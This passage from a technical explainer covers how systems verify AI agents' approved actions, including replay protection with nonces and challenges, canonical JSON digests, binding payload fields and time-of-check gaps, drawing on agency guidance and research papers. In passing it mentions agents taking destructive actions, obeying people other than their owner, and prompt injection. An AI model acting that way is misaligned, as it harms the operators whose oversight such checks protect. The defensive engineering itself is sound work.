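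The agencies also warn that attackers may alter, replay or forge messages between an agent's components. They want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and they would bar agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the guidance calls for human approval of actions that are hard to reverse.

A signed approval can prove to an outsider who sent it, but TLS, like a MAC, can't prove who sent a message, because the two ends of a connection share the keys that protect their messages. The agencies therefore overstate what mutual TLS does when they advise using it between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message.

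The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would not let an agent request backup deletions at all. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was less restrictive in July 2026, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, expand from there, and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

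NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, was published in February. NIST (2026) invited comments on it until April, asking how to authorise agents, audit them and limit prompt injection. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, has summarised the comments and is still seeking views on the project's scope and on whether to build a demonstration, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post based on those comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

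OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of common risks in AI applications. The agencies recommend its material for working out what could go wrong before deployment. Kodathala uses OWASP's categories to classify destructive actions by agents as "excessive agency", and agents' obedience to people other than their owner as both "excessive agency" and "prompt injection".

None of this guidance creates a legal duty by itself, but a regulator or a contract could require a company to follow it.

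### When approving every action is the wrong choice

Requiring a person to approve every action would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. If the agent issues 400 commands a day and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take more than three hours, and the agent has to wait for every one. An operator who has just approved 200 harmless commands is also unlikely to read the next one carefully, so a valid signature on a dangerous command would be weak evidence that the operator had properly reviewed it.

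For low-risk work, limiting the damage in advance often makes more sense. A sandbox keeps the agent's actions away from the machines that matter, and a narrow credential might let it only read disk usage on node-7 and restart one service. The agencies recommend both isolation and restricted access, with more autonomy as the organisation gains experience. SpruceID, which builds identity software and so has an interest in the answer, proposes using signed policies to grant an agent's ordinary permissions in advance. The agent would ask a person or another authorised agent only when it needed more.

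These measures work less well when the task itself is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that an agent needs access to files, tools and the network to do its job, which limits what a sandbox can prevent. For example, an agent can't free space on node-7 if its sandbox excludes that node's disk. A credential that permits deleting only files older than 30 days in /srv/backup would stop a change from 30 days to 3, but not a replay a month later.

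The company could also make the action less dangerous by having node-7 move old backups to a holding area for two weeks before deleting them. The agent could request the move without approval, and the operator would need to approve only the final deletion. This would not free any space until the two weeks were up, so it suits a disk that is filling slowly better than one that is nearly full.

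## How does a node avoid running the same command twice?

Checking the signature does not stop a replay, because a replayed command still carries its original, valid signature. Node-7's check uses only the public key, the message and the signature, so an approval that passes today will pass again next month. A longer key or a better signature scheme would not prevent this.

To refuse the second copy of a command, node-7 needs something that has changed since the first: the time, a record it has kept, or a new challenge it has sent. The formal model in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates proof that a request satisfies a policy from replay protection, which it treats as a "stateful" check. Requests in the model carry a nonce and a time, but these help only if the verifier compares them with its own records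 and clock.

If node-7 checks only a nonce chosen by the dispatcher, a compromised dispatcher can wrap an old approval in a new message with a new nonce. The operator's signature therefore has to cover an identifier for the approval itself, and node-7 has to remember which identifiers it has used.

### What the node must store and assume

| Remedy | What node-7 stores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
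| Timestamp | Nothing, but it needs a clock | The sender's clock and its own roughly agree |
| Counter | The highest number accepted from each sender | Commands arrive in order, and no sender loses count |
| Random nonce with a timestamp | Every nonce accepted recently | The clocks roughly agree, and the stored nonces survive |
| Challenge | The challenges it has issued and not yet seen answered | The signer can be reached to answer |

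If the signed data includes a timestamp, node-7 can refuse any command more than, say, 30 seconds old. A copy that arrives within those 30 seconds still runs, and anyone who can set node-7's clock back can make old commands look new. A command may also wait in the queue for hours, so the 30-second limit can apply only to the dispatcher's final delivery message. The operator's approval needs a longer limit.

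A counter lets a node detect repeated commands without a clock. The sender numbers its commands, and node-7 rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. But if command 42 arrives before command 41, node-7 will never run 41. Some systems reduce this problem by accepting each number within a recent range once, in any order. If the sender is restored from an old backup, it starts reusing numbers, and node-7 rejects its new commands.

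Random nonces can arrive in any order, and senders do not have to coordinate. But the list of used nonces would grow forever on its own, so engineers usually combine it with a timestamp. The node rejects old commands by their timestamps and uses the list to catch repeats among recent ones.

Node-7 can issue a challenge by generating a random value, sending it to the signer and accepting only a reply whose signature covers that value. It rejects a recorded reply because the signature covers an earlier value. Node-7 doesn't need a clock or a record of past commands, but the exchange takes two extra messages, and no commands can run while the signer is offline.

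### How power-grid equipment challenges a command

According to *Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017), most of the world's power grids use a protocol called DNP3. A control centre, called the "master", sends commands to "outstations", which are remote devices that open valves, start motors or change voltages. Some of these commands travel over unencrypted radio. Version 5 of DNP3 Secure Authentication, which became part of an IEEE standard in 2012, lets an outstation check the commands it receives.

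The specification, *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), requires outstations to treat every control, setpoint adjustment and parameter setting as critical. The outstation must challenge a critical command before taking any action on it. One reason the specification gives for this design is that it puts responsibility for security "on the device that requires authentication". The exchange has four steps:

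1. The master sends the command.
2. The outstation holds the command, raises a sequence number by one, and sends back a challenge containing that number and fresh random data.
3. The master computes a MAC over the challenge and the command together, using a secret session key, and returns it.
4. The outstation computes the same MAC and carries out the command only if the two match.

An attacker who recorded an earlier exchange can resend the command, but the outstation will issue a new challenge, which the recorded MAC will not match. The MAC also covers the command, so a MAC obtained for one command will not be valid for another.

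Three messages per command are a burden on a slow link, so the specification also offers an "aggressive mode" that uses only one. The master sends the command with a MAC that covers the most recent challenge it received and a sequence number that goes up each time. In effect, this is a counter that starts from an earlier challenge. By default, the session keys expire after about 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, which limits how long each series of numbers lasts.

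Cremers and colleagues modelled the whole protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for a proof of a security property or an attack that breaks it. They gave the attacker full control of the network and knowledge of any session key except the one in use. They used Tamarin to prove that every command an outstation accepts corresponds to a separate command that the user sent, so an outstation never accepts one message twice. The proof covers any number of sessions but assumes perfect cryptography. It concerns the design, so a manufacturer's device may still have flaws.

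Cremers and colleagues showed that an attacker cannot replay a reply from the ordinary exchange as an aggressive-mode command, because the aggressive-mode MAC also covers headers that identify the mode. An earlier analysis had claimed that this attack was possible. But they also found that the specification does not clearly require devices to check that sequence numbers rise, so an attacker could replay aggressive-mode commands on a device that accepts old numbers. The full challenge does not depend on that rule, since each one contains new random data.

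A fresh reply does not show who approved the command. The specification was meant to let an outstation identify the individual user behind the master. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019) explains that this failed because the master had to know every user's key to set up sessions, so it could impersonate any of them. The committee in charge declared the feature obsolete in version 5 and decided to remove it from version 6. *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* (DNP Users Group) lists an update to the standard and a new DNP3 Security Layer among recent and current work.

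Node-7 would have the same problem if the dispatcher answered its challenges, so the operator's own key has to sign the answer. But the operator may not be available to sign if the deletion reaches node-7 at three in the morning. One solution is for the signing program to fetch the challenge, a random value, from node-7 when the operator opens the request. The operator signs the value together with the deletion, and the signed approval can then wait in the queue. Node-7 keeps the value until it is used or expires. This would work for a few deletions a week but would be poorly suited to hundreds of commands a second.

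### How much memory nonces need

For heavy traffic, a nonce list is cheap. Suppose node-7 receives 200 commands a second and tolerates a clock difference of 30 seconds in either direction. It accepts a command stamped with time *T* from *T* − 30 to *T* + 30 on its own clock. If the command arrives at the earliest of those moments, a copy would remain acceptable for another 60 seconds, so node-7 has to keep the nonce for up to 60 seconds:

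200 commands per second × 60 seconds = 12,000 nonces

12,000 nonces × 16 bytes = 192,000 bytes, or 192 kB

A working database needs more space than this for expiry times and an index, but even ten times as much is under 2 MB.

Node-7 should calculate each nonce's expiry time from the command's timestamp. If it deleted each nonce 30 seconds after arrival, a command stamped 20 seconds ahead of its clock would remain valid after its nonce was gone, and node-7 would accept copies for another 20 seconds.

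Two senders could also pick the same random nonce by chance, in which case node-7 would refuse a legitimate command. Among *n* nonces there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and two random 128-bit values match with probability 1/2¹²⁸. The chance of any match is therefore at most about

*n*² / 2¹²⁹

For 12,000 nonces, the probability that any two match is about 2 × 10⁻³¹, small enough to ignore. With 32-bit nonces, node-7 would wrongly refuse a command roughly every half hour. The calculation assumes a sound random number generator. A copy of a running virtual machine, for example, may produce the same "random" values as the original.

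Approvals stay valid longer than delivery messages. If the operator's approval is valid for 24 hours, node-7 has to store its identifier for 24 hours after the approval was signed. At 50 approvals a day, it stores 50 identifiers. At 200 commands a second, storing every delivery nonce for a day would take 17.28 million entries and about 276 MB before overhead. It therefore makes sense to keep delivery nonces briefly and approval identifiers for longer.

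When the list of nonces is full, Node-7 must refuse new commands rather than discard entries early, because each discarded nonce becomes usable again. It should also store nonces only from commands with valid signatures, or strangers could fill the list with junk.

### Two copies at the same moment

A list of used nonces can still let a command run twice if two copies arrive at the same time. For example, two processes on node-7 might each receive a copy of a command that adds 100 GB to the node's disk. Process A looks up the nonce and finds nothing. Before A records it, process B looks it up and also finds nothing. Both then record the nonce and run the command, so the disk grows by 200 GB.

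Atomic consumption prevents this by checking that the nonce is unused and marking it used in a single indivisible step. For example, a database can require every nonce in a table to be unique. Both processes try to insert the nonce, the database accepts one insertion and rejects the other, and only the process that succeeded runs the command. The problem returns if the code looks up the nonce, inserts it in a separate step, and ignores whether the insertion succeeded.

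*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, examines this problem in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a user signs a "mandate" that lets an AI agent buy something while the user is away. AI agents often retry failed calls and run tasks in parallel, so one mandate can reach the payment system several times. According to the paper, AP2 specifies signatures and expiry times but does not require the recipient to refuse a second use before the mandate expires.

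Their verifier, a Python program, sits between the agents and the merchant. It registers each mandate's nonce with a "set if absent" operation, which succeeds only for the first caller. The team simulated many agents sending requests at once to a mock merchant. They compared the verifier with a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry. The full verifier stopped all of the attacks in three scenarios where the baseline stopped none, and the researchers report no false positives.

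Verification took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, both at 100 requests a second and at 10,000. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds and the nonce operation about 1 millisecond.

Those detection rates follow almost directly from the design, since the baseline could not detect repeats and the full verifier rejects any nonce it has stored. The experiment is better evidence that the checks add little delay, though the nearly constant times may be partly due to the simulation. A real database slows down when many processes compete for it. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that their result assumes strongly consistent storage, in which every verifier can immediately read what the others have written.

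Their test runs were too short to support their conclusion that nonce storage depends on peak concurrency. At 10,000 requests a second, with windows from 5 to 300 seconds, storage levelled off at about 12 MB. But each run lasted only 10 seconds, so none could have stored more than 100,000 nonces, at roughly 120 bytes each. In continuous operation, a 300-second window would hold 3 million nonces and take up about 360 MB. Storage depends on the request rate multiplied by the window, as it does for node-7.

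The published procedure also keeps each nonce for exactly one window after its first use, and it does not reject timestamps from the future. A mandate stamped five seconds ahead would therefore stay valid for five seconds after the verifier deletes its nonce. Calculating the nonce's expiry from the mandate's timestamp would fix this.

### Remembering across a restart

If node-7 keeps its nonces only in working memory, a crash erases them, and every command from the last minute can be used again. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system that deals with this problem. The system confines an AI coding agent so that it can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker.

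The agent's side signs each request, which includes a timestamp and a 128-bit nonce. The broker refuses requests that are more than 30 seconds old or more than 1 second ahead of its clock, and any request whose nonce it has already seen within that window. Before it accepts a request, it adds the nonce to a replay log and waits for the operating system to confirm that the entry is on disk. Otherwise, a power failure could erase the entry while it was still in a memory buffer.

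The broker also refuses requests signed before it started. If all clocks agreed, this rule would block every replay of a request accepted before a restart, because that request must also have been signed before the restart. But the broker accepts timestamps up to 1 second ahead of its own clock. If it accepts such a request and restarts within that second, the request's timestamp can be later than the start-up time, so the rule would not block a replay. The log on disk prevents a second run in this case.

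A node could do without the log by leaving a wider margin. With a tolerance of 30 seconds either way, node-7 would refuse every command stamped earlier than 30 seconds after start-up, which would mean refusing about half a minute of work after each restart. The same approach would disrupt approvals much more, because many of those in the queue would predate the restart and the operator would have to sign them again. Node-7 therefore needs to keep approval identifiers on disk.

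Writing to disk takes most of the time. In Commey's measurements, a request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, of which authentication, including the disk write, took about 3.6. One client could read about 200 small files a second through the broker, and up to 16 clients together reached about 300. The broker handles one request at a time under a single lock, which makes nonce consumption atomic but limits the broker's speed. It would only just keep up with node-7's 200 commands a second. A busier node could save many nonces in a single disk write, but each command would wait slightly longer.

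Commey ran 74 scripted attacks and then removed one protection at a time to see which defences mattered. Without the freshness checks, two more attacks succeeded: an ordinary replay and a replay after a restart. Two attacks are a small test, and Commey wrote both the attacks and the broker. The restart gap is stronger evidence because it had existed in the broker itself until Commey found and closed it.

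Commey fixed another flaw in how programs update the file that records approvals. If the broker marked an approval as used after the reviewer's program had read the file, the reviewer's program could then save its older copy and make the approval usable again. Each program now holds a lock from when it reads the file until it finishes writing.

Restoring a node from a backup causes a similar problem on a larger scale. If an administrator restores node-7 from yesterday's snapshot, its list of used approvals is also a day old. Node-7 should then refuse every approval signed before the restore unless it can recover the missing entries from elsewhere.

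### The same command on another node

Even a complete list of used nonces on node-7 does not protect node-8. If someone sends node-8 a copy of the deletion command, it finds no matching nonce in its own list and runs the command. If 200 servers each keep a separate list, one approval could authorise 200 deletions. OpenClaw has had a flaw that allowed this kind of replay across nodes.

The simplest remedy is to name node-7 as the audience in the signed data, so that node-8 refuses the copy. This works even when the network between the servers is down, because they do not have to communicate. Each name must be unique across the company and never reused. If an administrator replaces node-7 with a new machine that has the same name and an empty list, old approvals could work again until they expire. Giving each installation its own identifier avoids this.

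Naming one machine does not suit a job that any of ten workers may take. The workers can instead share one consumption store, a database in which a worker must register the nonce before starting the job. If the workers cannot reach the database, they have to refuse the job. If it fails and a standby copy without the latest entries takes over, a worker may run a job a second time. An intruder who controls the database can delete entries, so the database should not run on the dispatcher.

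A shared store also cannot detect when a command goes to the wrong machine the first time it is sent. If the dispatcher sends the deletion only to node-8, the nonce is still unused and the store accepts it. Lan and colleagues found the same limit when they tested their two checks separately. Single-use nonces alone stopped a mandate from being used twice in the same place, but did not stop attackers from redirecting it. Checking only a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope stopped redirection but not repeated use in the same place.

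For the backup deletion, the operator should include node-7's name in the signed command, and node-7 can keep its own list of commands it has already run. For jobs that any worker may take, the signed command can name the group of workers, and the group can keep that list in a shared store.

### Honest retries

Most repeated commands probably come from ordinary failures. Suppose node-7 deletes the files but its report gets lost. The dispatcher receives no result and sends the command again. Node-7 cannot distinguish this retry from an attack, because the bytes may be identical. Lan and colleagues' verifier returns "Replay Detected" in both cases. This prevents a second payment, but if an agent missed the first reply, the response to its retry doesn't show whether the payment went through.

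It is harder to decide when node-7 should mark the command as used. Node-7 can crash before, during or after the deletion, and the result of a retry depends on whether it marks the command before or after deleting.

| When node-7 crashes | If it marks the command first | If it marks the command last |
|---|---|---|
| Before it deletes anything | It refuses the retry, and the task is lost | The retry runs normally |
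| Partway through | It refuses the retry, and some files remain | The retry starts again from the beginning |
| After the last file, before it reports | It refuses the retry, although the work is done | The retry runs the whole command again |

If a node marks a command as used before running it, the command runs at most once. If the node marks it afterwards, the command runs at least once. Neither order guarantees that the command runs exactly once, because the files it changes and the record of used commands are in separate systems, and the node can crash between the two updates. The exception is a command that only changes the database that holds the record, because one transaction can save both changes or neither.

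*An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing as a standard, covers programs that ask a separate verifier whether an agent may act. The verifier can answer "allow" with a list of nonces and the time until which the program must keep each one. The program must save all the nonces in durable storage before acting. If any is already there, it must refuse the action despite the "allow". The draft forbids saving the nonces after the action, because that leaves a period in which a replay would succeed.

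Kondoju supplies tests for these rules, which check that a program saves a new nonce, refuses an old one and looks at every nonce in the list. The tests cannot show that the nonce reached storage before the action began, because that would require crashing the program at exactly the right moment. Kondoju advises developers to test that inside their own software.

Marking first is better for the backups. If a crash loses the deletion, the operator has to approve it again, whereas repeating it could remove files the company needs. For resizing images, where a repeat only wastes time, marking last is more practical.

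An idempotency key identifies the intended task and stays the same each time the dispatcher retries it, while each delivery gets a new nonce and timestamp. Before starting, node-7 atomically stores the key with the status "started". When it finishes, it changes the status to "finished" and saves the result. If a retry arrives later, node-7 returns the saved result without repeating the deletion. An attacker who replays the command can't trigger a second deletion either.

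If node-7 restarts and finds a task marked "started", the mark does not show how far the task got. The node can check which files remain in the directory or prompt the operator, but it should not simply start again. Commey's broker also writes one audit record before an operation and another afterwards, but forcing these records to disk is optional, and Commey left that option off during the measurements. A power cut could therefore erase the record of a finished operation.

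The operator's signature has to cover the idempotency key, or a compromised dispatcher could attach a new key to the same approval and have the command run again. Node-7 should refuse a known key that arrives with a different payload, and keep the key for as long as the approval is valid. It should also check who is asking before it returns a saved result, which might list the names of confidential files.

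Often the requester can write the command so that a repeat does less harm. "Delete backups made before 1 September" covers the same period whenever it runs, while "delete backups older than 30 days" covers different files every day. With the fixed date, if node-7 crashes halfway, a retry finishes the job, and a replay a month later will usually find nothing left to delete. "Set the disk to 500 GB" is also safer to repeat than "add 100 GB". Node-7 still has to remember the approval, because somebody may have deliberately put an August backup back in the directory before a replay.

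## How does a node know the payload is the one that was approved?

A command can be new and still differ from the one the operator approved. If a bug in the dispatcher changes 30 days to 3, the approval is still unused, so node-7 won't catch the change by checking its record of past commands. It also has to compare the approval with the payload, which is everything that determines what the node will do: the command, its arguments and the context it runs in.

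The operator's signing program hashes the payload to produce the payload digest, which the operator signs. Node-7 later computes its own digest of the payload and runs the command only if the two digests match.

### Recomputing the digest

Suppose the dispatcher sends node-7 a command, a field containing the command's digest, and the operator's signed approval, which also contains a digest. Node-7 can't verify the command by comparing the two digests, because that comparison doesn't involve the command itself. An intruder in the dispatcher could change 30 to 3 in the command and leave both digests alone. The digests would still match and the signature would still be valid, so node-7 would run the altered command.

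Node-7 must instead compute

*h* = SHA-256(canonical form of the payload it is about to run)

and compare *h* with the digest that the operator signed. It can ignore any other digest in the message.

Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, applies the same rule to any system that carries out an agent's actions. The system must build its own description of the action from facts it controls. It may not copy a digest, an amount or a destination from the request without checking it, and it must refuse to act if it can't determine the value of a field that matters. In the backup example, each server should fill in its own name from its local configuration, so a command approved for node-7 produces a different digest on node-8.

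The check belongs in the code that launches the command, because a check in one user interface does not cover the others. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from a web publishing system, describes this mistake. One interface compared a digest to confirm that the reviewer had seen the current version of an action, but another did not supply a digest.

### Why equal payloads can have different hashes

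Many systems write payloads in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. The operator's signing program might write the deletion like this:

```
{"tool":"delete_backups","args":{"path":"/srv/backup","older_than_days":30},"node":"node-7"}
```

A dispatcher written in another language might read that text and write it out again with the fields in a different order:

```
{"node":"node-7","args":{"older_than_days":30,"path":"/srv/backup"},"tool":"delete_backups"}
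```

Both versions describe the same deletion and contain the same 92 characters, but in a different order. The third character is `t` in one and `n` in the other, so SHA-256 gives two unrelated hashes, and node-7 would refuse a legitimate command. An extra space would have the same effect.

The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed byte encoding for each payload. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one for JSON. A program that follows JCS does four things:

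1. It reads the JSON and stops if an object has two fields with the same name or if the text contains invalid characters.
2. It sorts the fields of every object by their character codes, including objects inside other objects. Lists keep their order.
3. It writes each string and number in one prescribed way, without spaces or line breaks between the parts.
4. It encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning text into bytes.

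Both versions of the deletion then become:

```
{"args":{"older_than_days":30,"path":"/srv/backup"},"node":"node-7","tool":"delete_backups"}
```

The signing program and node-7 now hash identical bytes. RFC 8785 is informational, not an official internet standard, but several 2026 proposals for agent approvals use it. Mih and Sokolov observe in *Canonical Payload Binding* (2026) that developers keep independently arriving at the same combination of a canonical form and an identifier computed from it.

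JCS leaves different spellings of the same thing unchanged, so `/srv/backup` and `/srv/backup/` produce different digests even though they name the same directory. So do two ways of encoding an accented letter in a file name. The program that creates the payload should therefore convert such values to one standard spelling before the operator signs. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that makes relative paths absolute and puts email addresses in lower case before hashing.

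A system can avoid canonical forms by signing the message's exact bytes and forwarding them unchanged. JSON Web Signature, a widely used format, protects those bytes by encoding them as plain text. Signing the exact bytes is simpler if the dispatcher only forwards the message. A canonical form is more useful when intermediate programs need to read, log or rebuild the payload, because the data remain ordinary JSON.

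With either method, two programs can still read the same text differently. If a payload contains `older_than_days` twice, first as 30 and then as 3, one program may keep the first value and another the last. The verifier would approve 30 while the deletion program used 3. JCS forbids repeated names for this reason. Node-7 should also pass the verified values straight to the deletion program, so that only one program interprets the text.

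### Numbers

JCS treats every number as an IEEE 754 double, the 64-bit format JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers, and writes it as JavaScript would, so `30`, `30.0` and `3e1` all become `30`. The format holds about 16 significant digits, so `333333333.33333329` becomes `333333333.3333333`.

A program that uses its language's default number formatting may get a different digest. Python writes 30.0 as `30.0` and one millionth as `1e-06`, while JCS requires `30` and `0.000001`.

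Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which checks agents' actions against an organisation's policy and can require human approval, has this problem. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit's approval design specifies RFC 8785, but its code writes floating-point numbers in Python's format, as the project's documentation acknowledges. They reported in October 2026 that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. The toolkit has versions for Python, TypeScript and other languages, so users could well combine two of them.

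This mismatch fails closed, since a legitimate command gets two different digests and the node refuses to run it. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish this from a collision, in which two different commands get the same digest, so an approval for one would work for the other. Even so, an administrator who keeps running into false refusals may switch the check off.

Large whole numbers can cause the more dangerous error. A double can represent all whole numbers exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, or 2⁵³ − 1. If a backup snapshot has the identifier 9007199254740993, a JavaScript program reads it as 9007199254740992, which may belong to another snapshot. If the verifier rounds identifiers and the deletion program doesn't, an approval for one snapshot also covers the other. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require developers to write such numbers as strings, which JCS leaves unchanged.

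Schrock (2026), in *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)*, goes further and rejects all JSON numbers with a fractional part, calling number formatting the leading source of disagreement between languages. Fractions and amounts of money must be strings. But "1.5" and "1.50" are different strings with different digests, so the program that creates the payload must choose one and nobody may change it afterwards. The 30 in the backup command avoids all of these problems because it is a small whole number.

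Rundgren and colleagues supply sample numbers with their correct output so that developers can find such disagreements before a verifier goes into use. The samples include edge cases such as minus zero, which becomes `0`.

### Where one field ends and the next begins

Some programs skip JSON and join the fields into one string before hashing it. This makes the boundaries between fields ambiguous, because "ab" followed by "c" gives `abc`, and so does "a" followed by "bc".

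Suppose the signing program joins the server's name to the number of days. Node-7 with 30 days and node-73 with 0 days would both produce `node-730`, so the operator's approval to delete month-old backups on node-7 would also be valid for deleting every backup on node-73. SHA-256 can't prevent this, because its input is the same in both cases.

A separator such as a vertical bar helps only if no field can contain that character. Writing each field's length in front of it is more reliable, and gives `6:node-7` and `2:30` in one case and `7:node-73` and `1:0` in the other. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* defines TupleHash, a hash function that encodes lengths this way, so ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") get different hashes. JSON puts strings in quotation marks and escapes any quotation mark inside them.

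Signed data also need a purpose label. Suppose the operator's signing program also signs the digests of refused requests to keep a record of them. If an approval is only a signature over the payload digest, node-7 cannot distinguish a signed refusal from an approval. Adding a label such as "backup-approval-v1" to the signed data solves this, provided node-7 rejects approvals without that label. The functions that NIST defines accept such a label, called a customization string. ASU puts its label in a canonical JSON object with the payload digest, the approval's identifier and a nonce, and the approver's device signs the hash of that object.

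Researchers disagree about whether the payload digest needs its own label. Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, builds one into a value that links an approval to records of what was done. Schrock leaves the label out of the action identifier so that systems with different approval formats can compute the same digest for the same action. Instead, the hashed object includes its type, which the verifier must check. Either approach can work for node-7 as long as the data the operator signs include a purpose label.

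### What to include in the payload

A digest protects only the fields that go into it. Schrock gives the example of a bank transfer described only as `{"action": "wire"}`. Its digest can be cryptographically sound and still leave the amount, the currency and the recipient open. Covering a field with the digest, so that any change to it invalidates the approval, is called binding. The backup deletion shows what could change if a field were not bound:

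| Field | What could change without binding |
|---|---|
| Tool | Node-7 could pass the approved path to a program that erases the whole directory |
| Arguments | 30 days could become 3 |
| Target node | Node-8 could delete records that the company must keep |
| Working directory | The relative path `backup` could mean `/srv/backup` or `/home/backup` |
| Environment | A variable set before launch could point the program to different settings |
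| Executable | Someone could install another program under the same name |
| File contents | A file listing the backups to keep could lose some of its entries |
| Container image | The label `cleanup:latest` could come to refer to a newer version that deletes more |

A container image is a package that holds a program together with the files it needs. Node-7 runs the deletion program directly, so the complete payload could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

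```
{
  "tool": "delete_backups",
  "args": {"path": "/srv/backup", "older_than_days": 30},
  "node": "node-7",
  "working_directory": "/srv",
  "environment": {},
  "executable": "sha256:4c1f...",
  "files": {"/etc/backup/keep.txt": "sha256:a09b..."},
  "container_image": null
}
```

A command's arguments should be separate values rather than one line of text. If node-7 gives a line of text to a command interpreter, the interpreter splits it at spaces and acts on special characters, so a file name that contains either can change the command. ASU avoids this by storing each command as a list of arguments.

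The environment is a set of named values that a program inherits when it starts, and a server may have dozens of them. If the digest covered them all, changing the server's display language could invalidate every waiting approval. It is simpler for node-7 to start the program with an empty environment and add only the variables listed in the payload.

Some variables contain passwords, which should not appear in a payload that the dispatcher can log. Schrock's format for authorization receipts lets a payload carry a salted hash instead, which is a hash of the secret combined with random data. The executing system must be able to recompute this hash. A short password is still at risk, because anyone who has the random data can try guesses until one matches the hash.

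Binding the executable also means that the operator has to approve any waiting deletions again whenever an administrator updates the deletion program, because the program's hash changes. That is tolerable for a few deletions a week. For hundreds of routine jobs, the payload could instead name the software's publisher, and the node could accept any version with that publisher's signature. The company would then be trusting the publisher not to make harmful changes to the program.

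### Rejecting unknown arguments

Suppose the agent adds an argument, `"include_archive": true`, which makes newer versions of the program also delete the long-term archive. If the agent adds it before the operator signs, the digest covers it and node-7's comparison succeeds, even though the operator may not have known what the argument meant.

A closed schema prevents this. It lists the arguments a tool accepts and their types, and the verifier rejects everything else. In ASU, every tool can have a closed schema, and the gateway denies a call with an unknown argument instead of hashing it. A tool without a schema always requires approval, and the approver gets a warning.

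Schrock's action identifier is more permissive. An action must contain every required field, but it may also contain extra ones. The digest covers these extra fields, so nobody can change them after the approval, but the approver may not have understood them. A closed schema is safer for an irreversible deletion.

A closed schema slows changes, because someone has to update it on all 200 servers before agents can use a legitimate new argument. Node-7 must also use its own copy, since a schema that arrived with the command could permit anything. The schema can also limit values, for example by rejecting any deletion of backups less than seven days old.

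### Binding a name or binding its content

A digest that covers the path `/srv/backup` changes if the path changes, but not if the files in the directory do. It also doesn't depend on which backups are older than 30 days. If the command waits in the queue for three days, more backups will have reached that age, but the digest will be the same.

To bind the approval to the files' contents, node-7 can list the matching files when the agent makes its request, and the payload can include that list with a hash of each file. The operator then approves the deletion of those exact files. Hashing 2 TB of backups at 500 MB a second takes a little over an hour. File sizes and modification times are much quicker to compare and would reveal most accidental changes, but anyone who can write to the directory can fake them.

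Operators do not always want to bind the content. A command to empty a temporary directory should cover whatever is in it when the command runs. Binding content makes more sense for scripts, programs and container images, which should not change after review, and for irreplaceable files. For the backups, binding a list of file names and a fixed cut-off date may be a reasonable compromise.

A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, can also change what a name refers to. If `/srv/backup` is a link, someone could redirect it to another disk after the operator approves the deletion. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of swap in simulated trials, 20 for each design. The swap succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never when the approval was bound to the exact action. They say this result is expected because it follows from the designs.

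ASU follows links to their destination before hashing, but only if the program performing the action runs on the same machine as the gateway. A gateway on another machine can't follow node-7's links, so node-7 has to follow them itself. It should do this when preparing the request, so that the operator signs the real path, and again before the deletion.

### Changes between the check and the launch

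Node-7 may verify everything correctly at noon and start the deletion program a second later. In that second, another process could replace the program or redirect a link. This gap is called time of check to time of use (TOCTOU).

AI agents can have the same problem when they check something with one tool and later act on it with another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting the agent's prompt, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and replacing such a pair with one combined tool. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these defences together reduced the share of executed runs with this flaw from 12 to 8 per cent in a test on 66 tasks. The survey also describes a follow-up study that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has decided what to click.

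Node-7 controls the launch, so it does not depend on an agent planning well. It can protect the payload by keeping a private copy, computing the digest from that copy, and running the tool and arguments from the same copy. If it fetched the command from the queue again after the check, it might receive a different one. ASU stores the action when the agent first requests it and runs that stored version after approval. If the agent sends different arguments when it returns to collect the result, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. Schrock also requires the executing system to freeze the action, and forbids later components from rebuilding it from a request that can still change.

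If the payload uses a script stored elsewhere on the disk, it should refer to the script by its hash, because a private copy of the payload does not protect the script. Node-7 copies the script to a directory that other processes can't write to, checks the copy's hash and runs the copy. If it hashed the original and then launched it by name, someone could replace the file between the two steps. Node-7 should likewise request a container image by hash rather than by a label such as `latest`.

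Node-7 can protect the backup directory in a similar way by opening it once and deleting files through that handle. The handle still refers to the original directory even if someone then redirects a link in the path.

Other conditions can't be frozen or hashed in advance. For example, the operator may have approved the deletion only if the newest backup is readable. Node-7 can re-check this just before launch, which shortens the gap between check and deletion from hours in the queue to a fraction of a second but does not close it. If the backup software supports locks, node-7 can close the gap by holding a lock that stops the software from changing the files from the check until the deletion ends.

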